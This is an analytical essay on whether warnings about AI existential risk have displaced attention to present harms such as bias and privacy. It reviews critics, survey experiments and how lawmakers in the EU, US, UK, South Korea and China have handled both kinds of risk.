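Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, makes the displacement claim most bluntly. Cigarette companies asked for more research when scientists linked smoking to disease, but he argues that AI companies warn about a harm that hasn't happened yet, which makes existing harms look minor. He compares these warnings to Elon Musk's hyperloop, a plan to move passengers through tubes, which he says Musk promoted in 2013 to stop a Californian high-speed railway. His main political example is European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. In September 2023 she repeated the warning about extinction and praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

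The dates fit Kayser-Bril's account, but they also fit a simpler explanation, since France, Germany and Italy were attacking the Act that autumn on behalf of their own start-ups. Kayser-Bril also makes the subject sound newer than it was. Mady Delvaux warned the European Parliament in 2016 about losing control of machines.

Academic critics rely less on motives. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarizes their argument that talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to improbable disasters is lost to people whom AI already harms. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims, often with little support, and not much about infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They see the influence of this thinking in von der Leyen's speech, in Yoshua Bengio's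 role in drafting the EU's code of practice, and in California's SB 1047. Those examples show that existential risk reached politicians, but not that it displaced other subjects.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) add the moral objection that the field of AI safety decides whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, they contend that the "humanity" the field wants to save is modelled on wealthy white Westerners. They point out that most leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

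In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the displacement claim into two steps. First, talk of extinction must cause at least one of four things: more investment and hype, executives dominating policy debates, public discussion about the future, or bills about the future. Second, those effects must draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either step. They argue that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates without warning of extinction. They also note that Joe Biden's executive order dealt with bias and fraud, and that Newsom signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047.

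The veto is weaker evidence than they suggest, because legislators had already spent months on the bill, and the critics count legislators' time among the things that are scarce. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers. But the paper concedes that some remedies compete. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may do nothing to stop a model from escaping control.

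The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to make the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. In comments reproduced in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he says he sees no displacement in individuals' opinions or in the work of the coalitions that lobby governments. He says campaigners on safety and on ethics have often benefited from each other since Biden's order, despite their reluctance to cooperate. The blogger makes the reverse complaint, that hostility to "AI ethics" has made American officials suspicious of the word "safety" and so less willing to hear about extinction.

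The third account is about rivalry. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safeguards of every kind to win the AI race. Abiri thinks this fails even as strategy, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, too fast for any lead to justify the lost protection. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, names three especially prominent framings of AI in American policy debates: economic, geopolitical and ethical. Two of these favour the competitiveness argument, and none of the three is about catastrophe.

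Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, found some support for both Abiri and Kayser-Bril in 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. Faith in technology generally grew after ChatGPT, and executives often mentioned a risk only to present more technology as the answer. *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, likewise combines two of the accounts. The foundation complains that panic about a machine takeover distracts from bias and privacy, then says that fear of China pushed safety off the American political agenda. If the second claim is true, the panic did not hold politicians' attention for long either.

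Even if talk of catastrophe displaces bias and privacy, whether that is wrong depends on how likely catastrophe is. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to map the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mostly about forecasts and cause and effect, and much less about values. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years would want lawmakers to take time from other subjects to address it.

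### What alarming headlines do to worry

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe draws the public's attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent.

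Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The first study, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans, and the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. In June, Hoes and Gilardi repeated the main measures with 4,800 Americans.

The headlines about extinction modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen compared with the control group.

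| Rating of present harms | Effect in the earlier study | Effect in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |

After correction for the large number of tests, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). It disappeared in the third study, where every participant rated all the outcomes instead of one chosen at random. Whatever they had read, respondents thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

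The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming stories don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They can't rule out a small effect, or a larger one from years of coverage. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The third study was the team's own replication, and no outside group seems to have published one.

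Campaigners' own research suggests that present harms concern the public more readily than catastrophe does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction had not mobilised the public for long, while closer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health raised concern. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups of conservatives and liberals in the summer of 2026 responded best to a message that began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are small, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two subjects compete for the public's concern.

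### Worry is elastic, but legislative time is not

Worry and attention behave differently. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to the virus, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it any less. Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry, while the critics are talking about attention, mostly that of institutions.

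The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that public arenas such as the news media have a limited "carrying capacity", so social problems must compete for a place in them. Legislatures have stricter limits than newspapers. A voter can fear an engineered pathogen and a racist hiring tool at the same time, but a committee chair has to choose which subjects get a hearing, and negotiators can hold out for only so many clauses. A survey could therefore find that fear of catastrophe doesn't reduce voters' concern about bias, even while hearings on catastrophe were displacing hearings on bias.

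Research has no such limit, which may explain why its figures look different. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so the number of ethics papers still grew from 318 to 1,213. At the main technical conferences, however, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Fear of extinction is very unlikely to have caused this drop directly, because only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the rest were about understanding, attacking or training models.

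### What happened in the five systems

| System | Catastrophic risk and bias in law and policy |
|---|---|
| European Union | Moved together in the AI Act; partly traded places in the code of practice |
| US Congress | Moved together, since neither got a general law |
| California, New York and Illinois | Went into separate laws |
| United Kingdom | Moved together in Parliament, with no new AI law on either; traded places in the AI Security Institute |
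| South Korea | Moved together, in one Act |
| China | Went into separate texts: binding rules for bias, voluntary guidance for catastrophe |

The critics' best evidence comes from the first half of 2025, when the British institute, the drafters of the EU's code and the Trump administration all gave less weight to bias but kept loss of control or weapons on the agenda.

But official alarm about extinction was not rising at the time. The Paris summit that February had replaced talk of safety with talk of opportunity. If talk of catastrophe displaced bias, bias should have received less attention in 2023, when fear of catastrophe was strongest. Instead, that year the Parliament added a duty to assess effects on basic rights, and Biden signed an order covering both bias and catastrophic risk.

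Talk of catastrophe probably harmed the cause of fundamental rights in one indirect way. Companies and three governments resisted the European Parliament's duties on every foundation model over concerns about competitiveness. Negotiators then drew a narrower category, "systemic risk", from the debate about extreme dangers, and the code's drafters later cited that category when they removed discrimination from their list.

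In American states, catastrophic risk and present harms such as bias had separate sponsors and statutes, and often different opponents. The likeliest case of the two competing for legislators' time is in California, where a bill against algorithmic discrimination died in August 2024 as legislators were passing SB 1047. But no public record connects the two events, and Colorado had passed its own discrimination law that May. A year later, concern about present harms helped the effort to regulate catastrophic risk, because senators worried about children and musicians helped defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which had also threatened SB 53.

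In South Korea and China, talk of extinction can hardly be blamed for displacing bias and privacy. South Korean lawmakers barely discussed extinction, yet civil society groups still failed to get their list of prohibited uses into a bill built around promoting industry. China's binding rules cover bias but not loss of control, the opposite of what the displacement claim would predict, and regulators softened them mainly to help companies. The US Congress had also failed for years to pass a general law on algorithmic discrimination before ChatGPT, when few members had heard of existential risk from AI.

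Competitiveness therefore explains more of the losses than talk of catastrophe does, but it doesn't explain which risks the British institute chose to stop studying, since bias research cost British companies nothing.

### The missing records

To prove displacement, a historian would need evidence that somebody gave up a clause or hearing on bias to get one on catastrophe. That evidence would come from negotiators' notes from December 2023 and the code chairs' working papers from early 2025 for the EU, and from hearing requests that committee chairs turned down for Congress.

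Researchers could partly test this without secret documents by coding every AI hearing since 2016 by the minutes spent on bias, privacy, catastrophe and rivalry with other countries. If minutes on bias fell as minutes on catastrophe rose, while the total stayed level, the critics would have a strong case. If minutes on bias and catastrophe both fell as talk of China grew, that would strongly support Abiri's argument.

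Researchers could also test legislators directly. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators, varying the content at random (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Stories about AI, such as a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition, raised engagement by 30% compared with basic information about the sender. In both parties, messages about ethics did as well as messages about the economy and geopolitics. In a new version, researchers could send some legislators a warning about extinction, then count how many bills on discrimination those legislators sponsor over the next two years.
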